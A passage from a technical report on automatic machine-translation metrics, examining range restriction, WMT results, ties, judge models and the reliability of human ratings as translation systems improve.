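| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 33% |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | None |

The percentages are approximate because the correlations are rounded, but the first five are very similar. If removing the outliers reduced the spread of quality to a little over a third of what it was, that alone would account for the drop in all five metrics. The data are public, so anyone can check whether the spread shrank by that much. For English to Kazakh, the five percentages vary more, from 24% to 52%, but only nine systems remained there.

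YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text and uses no reference, behaved differently. If 35% of the spread remained, its correlation should have been about 0.64, but it was practically zero. YiSi-2 had correctly given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the human ones. It resembles the invented evaluator P from the first section.

Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati to English, most metrics had overrated a weak system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The effect also depends on which version of BLEU is used. On the same English to German systems, another version's correlation fell from 0.921 to 0.419, much further than sacreBLEU's.

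Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better and rarely need a correlation across a whole contest, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Among pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half. Even when the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, people found no significant difference in about a quarter of pairs.

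In this comparison, more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics. The authors took this as a sign of shared biases. The human ratings could also have been wrong for some of these pairs, since five fairly different metrics all contradicted them.

### A larger sample of system pairs

Microsoft had collected far more human judgments while developing its own translation systems. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.3 million sentence ratings, collected from mid-2018 to early 2021, covering 4,380 systems and 232 translation directions. In each round of evaluation, bilingual raters scored two to four systems' translations of the same set of about 500 sentences. This produced 3,344 pairs of systems for comparing all the metrics.

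They measured pairwise accuracy because some metrics use different ranges of scores for different languages, which makes a correlation across all the data misleading. They also grouped the pairs by how clearly people could tell the two systems apart, using the p-value of a statistical test on the human ratings. A small p-value means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the systems were equally good. The published groups overlap, so the table separates them. The accuracies in its first row come from subtracting figures in the paper.

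| p-value of the human difference | Pairs | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 (no clear difference) | 1,627 | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Between 0.05 and 0.001 | 541 | 91% | 75% | 74% |
| Below 0.001 (very clear difference) | 1,176 | 99% | 96% | 95% |

All three metrics are nearly always right when people see a very clear difference, and much less accurate when they do not. Errors of constant size would produce this pattern. Part of the low accuracy in the first row comes from the raters, whose ordering is uncertain there. If COMET and the raters each ordered 82% of these pairs correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 70%.

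The middle row is more informative about the metrics because people could distinguish these systems fairly reliably. BLEU got about one pair in four wrong, while COMET got fewer than one in ten wrong. A team comparing two similar systems could therefore gain a lot from a better metric, whatever caused the errors.

Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether COMET worked only on text like its training data, which was news translations from WMT. On pairs that people could distinguish, COMET's accuracy was 96.5% overall and 97.3% for news in target languages that WMT raters had never covered. On parliamentary discussions it was 93.6%, although that figure comes from only 78 pairs. The overlap metrics did far worse on the discussions, with chrF at 57.7%, even though they have no training data. These figures give little sign that unfamiliar languages or subjects make COMET less accurate, but they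 don't show how it handles translations better than those it was trained on.

One comparison closer to the choice between two strong systems covered 333 rounds of evaluation, in which raters compared Microsoft's best model from the previous year, its latest model and a competitor's system. When human ratings of two systems differed significantly, BLEU agreed with the raters on 99.4% of comparisons between the two Microsoft models but only 90.7% of those between Microsoft's latest model and the competitor's system. COMET agreed with the raters on about 98% of both.

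BLEU's near-perfect result may overstate how well it judges small improvements, because Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human raters. If BLEU scored a new model lower, the model would have been dropped before anyone rated it, even if people would have preferred it. The researchers suspect they lost good models this way, but acknowledge that the remaining pairs may simply have been easy for every metric.

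The study groups system pairs by how clearly the two systems differ, not by how good both are, so it does not include a matched-gap test. Microsoft published the human ratings and metric scores, so a researcher could run one by dividing the 541 pairs in the middle row equally into stronger and weaker ones within each language pair. Assuming the pairs are independent, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of eight percentage points in COMET's accuracy, but it could easily miss a smaller drop. Newer metrics could not be tested this way because Microsoft did not release the translations.

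### The 2025 contest

By 2025, many of the systems in WMT's translation contest were large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that translation systems had improved so much that the organisers looked for harder texts. They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality, and checked by hand that these were not simply garbled.

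For the human evaluation, the organisers kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. They applied this selection to news, speech and social media, but had too little literary text to be as selective with it. Literary text received the highest human scores and speech the lowest. The speech scores were probably low because the systems had to work from automatic transcripts that contained errors.

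Both choices should spread the systems further apart and so reduce range restriction. They also make it hard to compare the 2025 results with those from earlier years. The metrics had to score whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly established their reliability on single sentences. Some of the source text also contained transcription errors.

In August 2025, before the human ratings were ready, the organisers released *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most languages, its overall score, AutoRank, combined up to five evaluators. Three were trained metrics (MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi), and two were language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) prompted to rate translations. The best system in each language pair received a score of 1.

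AutoRank also determined which systems people rated. The organisers could have people evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair, so they chose the eight with the best automatic scores among the smaller, openly available models, then added the highest-scoring systems from those that remained. People might therefore never have rated a good system that the metrics badly underrated, and comparing the two rankings cannot reveal such an error.

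Some rankings changed a lot even among the systems that people rated. The table lists some of the largest changes, counting only the 18 machine systems that people rated in each language pair.

| Translation from English into | System | Place in AutoRank | Place by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | Joint 12th |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10th | 1st |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15th | 2nd |
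| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 7th |
| Japanese | In2x | 2nd | 12th |
| Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10th | 3rd |
| Russian | CommandA-WMT | 2nd | 8th |
| Russian | Claude 4 | 12th | 5th |
| Chinese | Claude 4 | 12th | 3rd |

Neighbouring ranks often reflect differences too small to be statistically significant, but the gap in Egyptian Arabic is much larger. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, while both prompted judges, whose instructions named the target language, ranked GPT-4.1 higher. Because the trained metrics missed a basic failure here, the result is weak evidence of how they handle excellent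 translations.

AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs. By human score, it was the best machine system in only one of those 15, English to Korean, and its median place was fourth. Its developers had trained it to get higher scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from another language model prompted to rate translations. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may explain the discrepancy. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

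Comparing three strong systems helps to separate that explanation from a general weakness in judging good translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models that the organisers prompted themselves. People rated both models in 14 of the language pairs where AutoRank used trained metrics. AutoRank put the two in the same order as people did in 11 of those pairs. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in all 14, but people did so in only two.

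The gaps in quality do not explain this difference. In the 12 of these language pairs where people rated translations from 0 to 100, the median gap was about 2 points between Gemini and GPT-4.1 and about 3 points between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT, so the second comparison should have been slightly easier. Fourteen language pairs are a small sample, and many of the same metrics and source texts recur across them. But an error that favours one system so consistently looks much more like a selection effect than range restriction.

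The individual evaluators' scores show the same pattern. For translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian, every trained metric in AutoRank ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, ranked Gemini higher in all nine languages, and people did so in eight. The trained metrics therefore shared an error that averaging them could not remove. GPT-4.1 is not necessarily a better judge in general, since it might favour the style of other general-purpose models.

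Cohere, the developer of Command A, also entered a version tuned for the contest, CommandA-WMT. AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher in all seven language pairs where it used trained metrics and people rated both versions. People also scored the tuned version higher in five of those pairs, but they scored the original higher for Czech to German (86.8 to 85.6) and for Egyptian Arabic (74.0 to 34.6).

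AutoRank agreed with human scores much more closely in some language pairs than in others. For English to Icelandic, where the human scores of the 18 machine systems ranged from 10.5 to 77.6, the Spearman correlation between AutoRank and those scores is about 0.95, with the sign reversed so that high values mean agreement. For English to Ukrainian, where the human scores ranged only from 79.8 to 90.3, the correlation is about 0.83. The lower correlation over the narrower range is consistent with range restriction.

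English to Japanese fits this pattern less well. Its scores ranged more widely than Ukrainian's, from 67.8 to 85.8, but the correlation was only about 0.63. Leaving out Shy-hunyuan-MT, In2x and KIKIS, three systems that AutoRank had placed much too high, raises it to about 0.86. Removing systems because they disagree is bound to improve a correlation, but the size of the change shows how much a few overrated systems can lower it.

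The organisers published the translations and the human ratings, so the 2025 data could also support a matched-gap test. For most language pairs, annotators rated every segment twice, so a researcher could use one set of ratings to choose the pairs of systems and the other to test the metrics. The researcher would have to leave out, or analyse separately, any systems that used metrics in training or to select their output.

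## Scoring individual translations that are nearly free of errors

Averaging a metric's scores over hundreds of segments removes most of their random error, so the metric can rank two systems correctly even if many of its scores for single segments are wrong. Averaging does not help a developer who uses a metric to pick the best of several translations of one sentence. If the translation system is good, most of the candidates will contain only small mistakes or none.

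Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested metrics in this situation using MQM ratings from the WMT contests of 2022 and 2023. Depending on the dataset, annotators had found no errors in 19% to 63% of the translations, and no major errors in at least 53%. The researchers called a translation high-quality if its MQM score was above −5. With the usual penalties, such a translation has no major errors and at most four minor ones.

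For each metric, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the MQM scores in three ways. The pooled correlation puts the translations of all source texts in one list, so a good translation of one text is ranked against a bad translation of another. The same-source correlation compares only translations of the same text, then averages over the texts. The strictest test uses only source texts that every system translated to a high standard. This left fewer texts, so they also drew ten random samples of the same size from the full data to check that sample size did not cause the difference in correlation.

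The table gives their results for English to German in 2023, where the texts were whole paragraphs. MetricX-23 and COMET are trained metrics that return a single score. MaTESe and xCOMET-XXL, a much larger relative of COMET, also mark individual errors. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation without a reference. The last column, calculated here from the range restriction formula, shows how much the spread of quality would have to shrink for the correlation to fall from its same-source value to its high-quality value.

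| Evaluator | Pooled | Same source | Same source, all high-quality | Remaining spread that would explain the last fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 76% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 63% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 63% |
| MaTESe | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 72% |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 40% |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 46% |
| chrF | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 50% |

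Most of the trained metrics correlate much less well with human ratings when each translation is compared only with others of the same text, even before any bad translations are removed. MetricX-23, for example, drops from 0.68 to 0.45. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train most metrics on ratings of single translations and not on comparisons between translations. But a metric can also raise its correlation across pooled texts by recognising which texts are difficult. If every system translates a hard paragraph badly, the metric can gain by giving all of those translations low scores, even if it cannot tell which is the least bad. Comparing translations of one text removes that advantage and also narrows the range of quality.

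BLEU and chrF, by contrast, do better when comparing translations of the same source text. The paper attributes BLEU's improvement to the fact that it was originally used for such comparisons. Another possible reason is that some references are harder to match than others, for example because the human translator worked more freely. Such a reference lowers every translation's overlap with it, which does no harm when those translations are compared only with one another.

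### How much of the fall comes from a narrower range

The fall from 0.45 to 0.30 for MetricX-23 could occur even if the metric is no worse at judging good translations. By the range restriction formula, the metric's errors could stay the same and the fall would still occur if the spread of quality among the high-quality translations were 63% of the spread in the full data.

Agrawal and colleagues do not report the spread of scores, but the scoring system limits it. If high-quality translations score between −4 and 0, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 2 points, and it will often be nearer 1. A single translation with two major errors would extend the full range far below −4. Suppose ten systems' translations of a paragraph score 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3, −6 and −11. The standard deviation is 3.2 points for all ten and 1.0 for the best eight, or 30% of the original. With that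 much narrowing, an evaluator's correlation of 0.46 would fall to 0.15. COMET and GEMBA-MQM both started at 0.46 and ended above 0.15.

These ten scores are invented, so they show only that range restriction could easily explain a fall of this size. The formula is also approximate here, because it describes a single Pearson correlation and these figures are rank correlations averaged over many texts, with many tied ratings. The paper's Pearson correlations give similar results, with required spreads of 67% for MetricX-23, 46% for COMET and 75% for GEMBA-MQM.

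Range restriction cannot explain why COMET's correlation fell to 0.20 and GEMBA-MQM's only to 0.37. Both evaluators judged the same translations and started with about the same correlation, so if neither one's errors had changed, their correlations should have fallen to about the same value. The same-source correlations vary by about 0.04 from one random sample to another, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. COMET may make larger errors on good translations, or GEMBA-MQM may make smaller ones. GEMBA-MQM could well be more precise at the top of the scale, because it adds up penalties, and a wrong decision about a minor error changes the score by 1 point, compared with 5 for a major error.

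Results for other datasets vary widely. For English to German in 2022, annotators found no errors in 51.5% of the translations. Restricting the test to high-quality translations made little difference there, with an earlier version of MetricX falling from 0.40 to 0.35 and MaTESe from 0.36 to 0.35. For Hebrew to English in 2023, the share without errors was almost the same, at 50.8%, but MetricX-23 fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Failure on error-free translations therefore does not explain the difference by itself. The difference might come from how bad the remaining translations were, but checking this would require the standard deviations.

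The ratings and metric scores are public, so a researcher could calculate the spread and also compare a metric's accuracy on pairs of translations rated 0 and −1 with its accuracy on pairs rated −10 and −11. This matched-gap test would need many pairs, since a one-point difference may only mean that an annotator overlooked a minor error.

### Ties

Good translations also receive many identical human scores. Suppose that six of ten translations have no errors, three have one minor error and one has two. Of the 45 possible pairs, 18 are ties. Most trained metrics calculate scores to many decimal places and almost never give two different translations the same score, so they will rank the six error-free translations in a meaningless order.

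This limits the correlation that such a metric can reach. If a group of n translations contains sets of t tied ones, the highest possible Spearman correlation for scores without ties is

√(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n))

where the sum runs over the tied sets. In the example, the limit is 0.87, even for a metric that ranks every untied pair correctly. If all ten translations are perfect, the human scores do not vary and the correlation is undefined.

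An accuracy measure can include ties by counting a pair as correct when the metric orders an untied pair as people do, or when both the metric and the people score the pair as tied. A metric that never produces ties could then get at most 27 of the 45 pairs right, or 60%. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) therefore proposed tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold, chosen to maximize each metric's accuracy. If a metric scored the six perfect translations between 0.90 and 0.92 and everything else below 0.87, a threshold of 0.02 would turn the 15 meaningless orderings among the six into correct ties.

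According to Agrawal and colleagues, Deutsch and colleagues found that most metrics predicted ties poorly, while evaluators such as GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe did better. Both list errors and add up the penalties, so they give two clean translations the same score. This may be another reason why they lost relatively little in the high-quality test. Tie calibration makes the comparison with other metrics fairer, but setting its threshold requires human ratings, which a developer choosing among new translations does not have.

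### Recognising a translation without errors

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics can detect that a translation is error-free. This matters more than the translation's rank when someone has to decide whether to publish a medical leaflet. They rescaled the metrics so that the top score was 1 and required a score of at least 0.99 for a translation to count as error-free. Nine of the 15 metrics, including BLEU, chrF, BLEURT and COMET, did not give error-free translations such a score.

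According to the paper, the trained metrics behave this way because their developers fitted them to direct assessments, which often disagree with MQM. The training method probably contributes too. A metric that minimises squared error predicts the average rating of similar translations. Some translations that the metric cannot distinguish from a perfect one contain errors, so it scores even the perfect one below the maximum.

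The metric therefore scores the best translations too low, but it may still rank them correctly. A metric that gave 0.93 to every clean translation and less than 0.90 to all others would fail the 0.99 test, even though a threshold between 0.90 and 0.93 would separate the two groups perfectly. A fairer test would choose the best threshold for each metric.

The metrics that reached 0.99 made different mistakes. MetricX and xCOMET-XL favoured precision, so most of the translations they passed as clean were clean. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe favoured recall, so they found more of the clean translations but also passed more with errors. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of precision and recall in every language pair. However, it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where people had marked some. Because GEMBA-MQM runs on GPT-4, this suggests that the model favours its own output. Averaging over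 many segments would not remove such a bias.

### Two works by Galen

A study of translation from ancient Greek does report the spread of quality, so we can check the formula directly. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translate 20 passages by the physician Galen. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, an explanatory work with two published English translations, and ten from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a collection of recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had written it, then resolved their disagreements. A version of MQM converted the errors into a score out of 100, with a penalty of 25 for a critical error and an adjustment for length.

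The translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 (standard deviation 4.8), and those of the drug recipes averaged 79.9 (standard deviation 26.2). The table compares each metric's Pearson correlation with the specialists on the two works. The middle column gives the correlation the range restriction formula predicts for *On Mixtures* if the metric's errors were as large there as on the recipes.

| Metric | Drug recipes | *On Mixtures*, predicted | *On Mixtures*, observed |
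|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| COMET | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| chrF++ | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics cannot distinguish among good translations. That is sound practical advice for anyone choosing between two good translations of Galen. But the formula predicts correlations below 0.15 for six of the seven metrics, and the researchers had little chance of detecting correlations that small with 30 translations of *On Mixtures*. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 with 80% probability would take about 380 translations.

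Only BERTScore's result is at all surprising. The 95% confidence interval around its correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.44 to 0.27, so the predicted 0.28 is just outside. The prediction is also uncertain, because it rests on a correlation from another 30 translations. Both estimates are less certain than they look, because three translations of the same passage are not independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERTScore makes larger errors on good translations.

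The high correlations on the recipes also call for some caution, because all three models did badly on two passages dense with names of minerals and plants. ChatGPT scored 0 on one of them. Without those two passages, the recipes averaged 91.4 and the standard deviation fell to 7.5. By the formula, BERTScore's correlation on the remaining 24 translations should be about 0.42, which could be checked with the published data.

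Much of the 0.85 may therefore reflect the difficulty of the passages. The share of rare Greek words in a passage doesn't depend on the translation, yet it correlated at −0.97 with average quality across the ten recipe passages, or −0.71 without the two worst. A metric could do well on the recipes by giving hard passages low scores, as it can in a pooled correlation over WMT segments.

COMET's most obvious errors in this study are on bad translations. It gave 73 out of 100 to the ChatGPT translation that the specialists scored at 0, while its average for *On Mixtures* was 80. The specialists' scores for the two failed passages and the other recipes differed by 57 points, while COMET's differed by about 5. COMET's training data came from modern languages, so these passages of ancient pharmacology were both unlike its training data and badly translated.

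The comparison between the two works isn't perfectly controlled. *On Mixtures* had two reference translations, and for BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT the researchers kept the higher of the two scores. The recipes had only one reference, which a member of the team wrote for the study. The models may also have seen the published translations of *On Mixtures* during training.

### The 2025 contest for evaluators

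The 2025 WMT contest tested many more evaluators, though not specifically on good translations. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs. The table gives some of the average results for the 14 pairs with a reference translation. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a language model to compare the meaning of words in the translation and the reference, but they aren't trained on human ratings. TASER-Ref is built on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

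| Evaluator | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Large language models did best at the system level, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three places at the segment level, ahead of all the trained metrics. The lead is small, with COMET-22 1.5 percentage points behind chrF.

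As a check, the organisers included two Sentinel evaluators that deliberately lack information. Sentinel-cand is given only the translation, without the source or a reference, and still reaches 0.494. This is within 7 points of the winner, so the test does not separate good evaluators from poor ones very well.

Sentinel-src takes only the source text as input, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. The segment measure compares translations of the same source and rewards correctly predicted ties, so Sentinel-src is correct only on pairs that people also scored as ties. Its score of 0.193 therefore implies that people tied about 19% of the pairs. An evaluator that never predicted a tie and ordered the other 81% at random would score about 0.40.

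Claude 4 scored only 0.352 on segments, but it was among the best at ranking systems, so it is very unlikely to have ordered segments less accurately than chance. Most likely, it gave many translations of the same text identical scores, as happens when a model often answers with the same round number. Tie calibration can merge two close scores into a tie, but it cannot separate translations that received the same score. Averages over many segments are rarely tied, so identical segment scores have little effect on a ranking of systems. DeepSeek-V3 and Command A were also below 0.40 on segments and around 0.80 on systems. If ties are the reason, these weak results reflect the coarseness of the models' scores more than their ability to recognise a better translation.

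### Possible reasons for the simple metrics' success

Lavie and colleagues checked whether their measure of agreement on systems had favoured the simple metrics. They replaced it with ordinary pairwise accuracy, and the results barely changed.

When the organisers kept only translation systems whose developers were very unlikely to have tuned them with metrics, COMET-22's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and chrF's fell from 0.789 to 0.786, which narrowed the gap from 8 points to less than 2. Most of chrF's advantage on systems therefore seems to come from a selection effect, in which COMET-22 overrated translations that developers had optimised for similar metrics. The organisers did not report the same analysis for segments, where the gap was already small.

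The quality of the references also mattered. In five language pairs, people rated the human reference above every machine translation. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), the reference ranked in the middle. Agreement on systems for YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU, BERTScore and spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those three pairs than in the other five.

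A metric that rewards similarity to a reference could make larger errors on better outputs, because it penalises a translation for being different even if the difference is an improvement. This will happen more often as systems get better. Range restriction may account for part of the drop, because strong systems in well-resourced languages tend to be close in quality. But GPT-4.1, which used no reference, lost only 0.03 between the same groups of languages, so range restriction is unlikely to be the whole reason. Several small language models improved by as much as 0.20, perhaps because they handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Icelandic or Estonian.

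The results are hard to apply to nearly perfect translations because the contest used difficult paragraphs, newly added languages and a mix of good and bad systems. The selection of texts for human rating may also have helped chrF. The organisers used chrF to find the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, which left out texts on which chrF would have given the systems nearly equal scores. The selection of systems may have hurt the trained metrics, because AutoRank, which was used to choose the systems, relied partly on those metrics and so picked systems whose scores on them differed less.

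The organisers also calculated how large a difference between two systems' scores has to be to meet each of two standards. For COMET-22, a difference of 0.004 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant in a test on the metric's own scores, but the difference has to reach 0.017 for an 80% chance that human ratings support it. For GPT-4.1, the two figures are 1.5 and 6.1 points. A significance test on the metric's scores accounts only for chance in which segments were included in the test set. It ignores any error that consistently favours one system, as well as noise in the human ratings. The difference between two strong systems can easily fall between the two figures.

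De Gibert and de Gibert (2026) cited the contest's results in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* when they chose chrF++ as their main metric. In their own human comparisons of Spanish-to-Esperanto translations, however, MetricX agreed with people better than chrF++ did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.33 against 0.12. MetricX is a trained metric, and it did better even though the human ratings used to fine-tune it included no Esperanto.

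### Judge models in 2026

Newer language models can be much better at listing individual errors than the prompted models of 2025. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) used 300 English texts from the WMT contests of 2024 and 2025, each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in every translation. The researchers used two sets of marks as the standard and the third to measure how well another expert would do.

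Each model received short instructions and two worked examples on which several experts had agreed. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for individual errors, so it is high only if an evaluator finds most of the errors and reports few false ones. The last column gives the share of the 300 pairs in which the evaluator picked the translation with the better MQM score. All figures are percentages.

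| Evaluator | F1 for errors | Major errors found | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 67.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 72.2 | 65.7 |
| All three combined | 52.1 | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM prompt with GPT-5.4 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 58.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 33.5 | 58.3 |

With 300 pairs, the standard error of these ranking figures is about 2.5 to 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the expert's, while xCOMET-XXL, one of the best metrics in the 2024 study of high-quality translations, scores 16 points below Gemini. Both judged the same pairs against the same human standard, so neither range restriction nor noisy ratings can explain the gap. If the errors are normally distributed and the human standard is exact, a gap this large implies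 that xCOMET-XXL's errors are roughly three times as large as Gemini's. At least some of the disagreement between older metrics and people is therefore avoidable.

The prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.4 found far fewer errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt than with the new one. In an earlier round with GPT-5.2, adding worked examples based on ordinary WMT annotations lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, while two carefully chosen examples from the experts raised it to 44.8. A judge model's low score may therefore be due as much to its prompt as to its ability in the languages.

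Popov and colleagues found that putting both translations in one prompt also helped some models rank them. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 68.0% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, and from 67.0% to 68.3% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models marked fewer errors this way, but a larger share of those they marked were right. This gives some support to the view that evaluators are less accurate at comparing translations of the same source text because they score each one in isolation.

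The new prompt may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers compared different designs on the same 600 translations they used for the final results, and the worked examples followed the same annotation rules as the human standard. They therefore also tested the finished prompt, with GPT-5.4, on older WMT ratings in other languages. For English to German, it ranked 60.7% of pairs correctly, the same as a second human annotator. For Chinese to English, it ranked 66.9% correctly, compared with 68.7% for the second annotator.

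On three language pairs from the 2025 contest, only 11 to 22% of the errors that GPT-5.4 marked matched one in the official annotations. Popov and colleagues point out that the contest's annotators marked far fewer errors than their own experts did, so some of the unmatched errors may be real mistakes that the annotators missed. Others may be false alarms. The study does not separate excellent translations from mediocre ones, so it does not show whether the judge models' remaining errors grow as translations improve.

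## Whether human ratings remain a reliable standard

An evaluator's measured accuracy depends on whose ratings researchers use as the standard. If people find it harder to tell which translation is better as systems improve, the evaluator's agreement with their ratings will fall even though the evaluator has not changed.

Human ratings contain both random and systematic errors. One rater may overlook a mistranslation that most others would catch, but extra ratings average out random errors like this. Most raters share systematic errors, such as a preference for translations that follow the source word for word. Extra ratings from similar people don't remove these errors, and an evaluator trained on those ratings will learn them.

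### The same translations, rated again

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Noisy ratings make that standard easier to meet because they hide real differences. *Attaining the Unattainable* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translation.

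*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared several groups of raters on translations from the 2020 WMT contest. It used ten translations of each text, some by machine systems and some by people, for English to German and Chinese to English. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM, and six others gave scores from 0 to 6. Crowd workers, untrained people paid for small online tasks, also scored from 0 to 6. WMT had already collected its own ratings from 0 to 100. The table ranks the English to German translations by each group's ratings.

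| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd workers | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

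Both groups of professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine system. One of these, Human P, is a paraphrase made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, and the crowd workers ranked two machine systems above it. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

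WMT's raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation. They also gave fewer than one rating per two segments and rated different documents for different systems, which adds random error.

For Chinese to English, WMT used crowd workers who compared each translation with a human reference. Of the nine translations they rated, they ranked the only human one last, while both groups of professionals ranked it above all eight machine systems. The correlation between the WMT and MQM averages is −0.69 across all nine translations but 0.28 across the eight machine systems alone, so the negative figure comes from the ratings of the one human translation.

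Professionals also saw larger differences between translations. On the 0 to 6 scale, their average ratings for the German translations ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd workers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31.

Even professionals need many ratings to rank strong systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 segments per system must be rated under MQM for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, for the ranking to reach an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from all their data. These estimates cover only random error, because both rankings come from the same professionals' ratings.

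### Why agreement changes with the raters

Freitag and colleagues also compared the metrics from the 2020 contest with both sets of human ratings. The table gives the average Kendall's tau at the system level.

| Translations compared | Agreement with WMT's ratings | Agreement with MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, machine only | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| English to German, with human translations | 0.39 | 0.12 |
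| Chinese to English, machine only | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chinese to English, with a human translation | 0.43 | 0.16 |

When only machine translation systems were compared, the metrics looked better if professionals supplied the ratings. Almost every metric agreed with the professionals' MQM ratings more closely than WMT's human ratings did. When human translations were included, the same metrics agreed much less with the professionals.

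In the Chinese to English data, eight machine systems form 28 pairs, and one human translation adds eight more. Adding it lowered tau from 0.44 to 0.16, so the average metric must have ranked the human translation below about seven of the eight machine systems. WMT's crowd workers had ranked it last, so including it raised the metrics' agreement with them.

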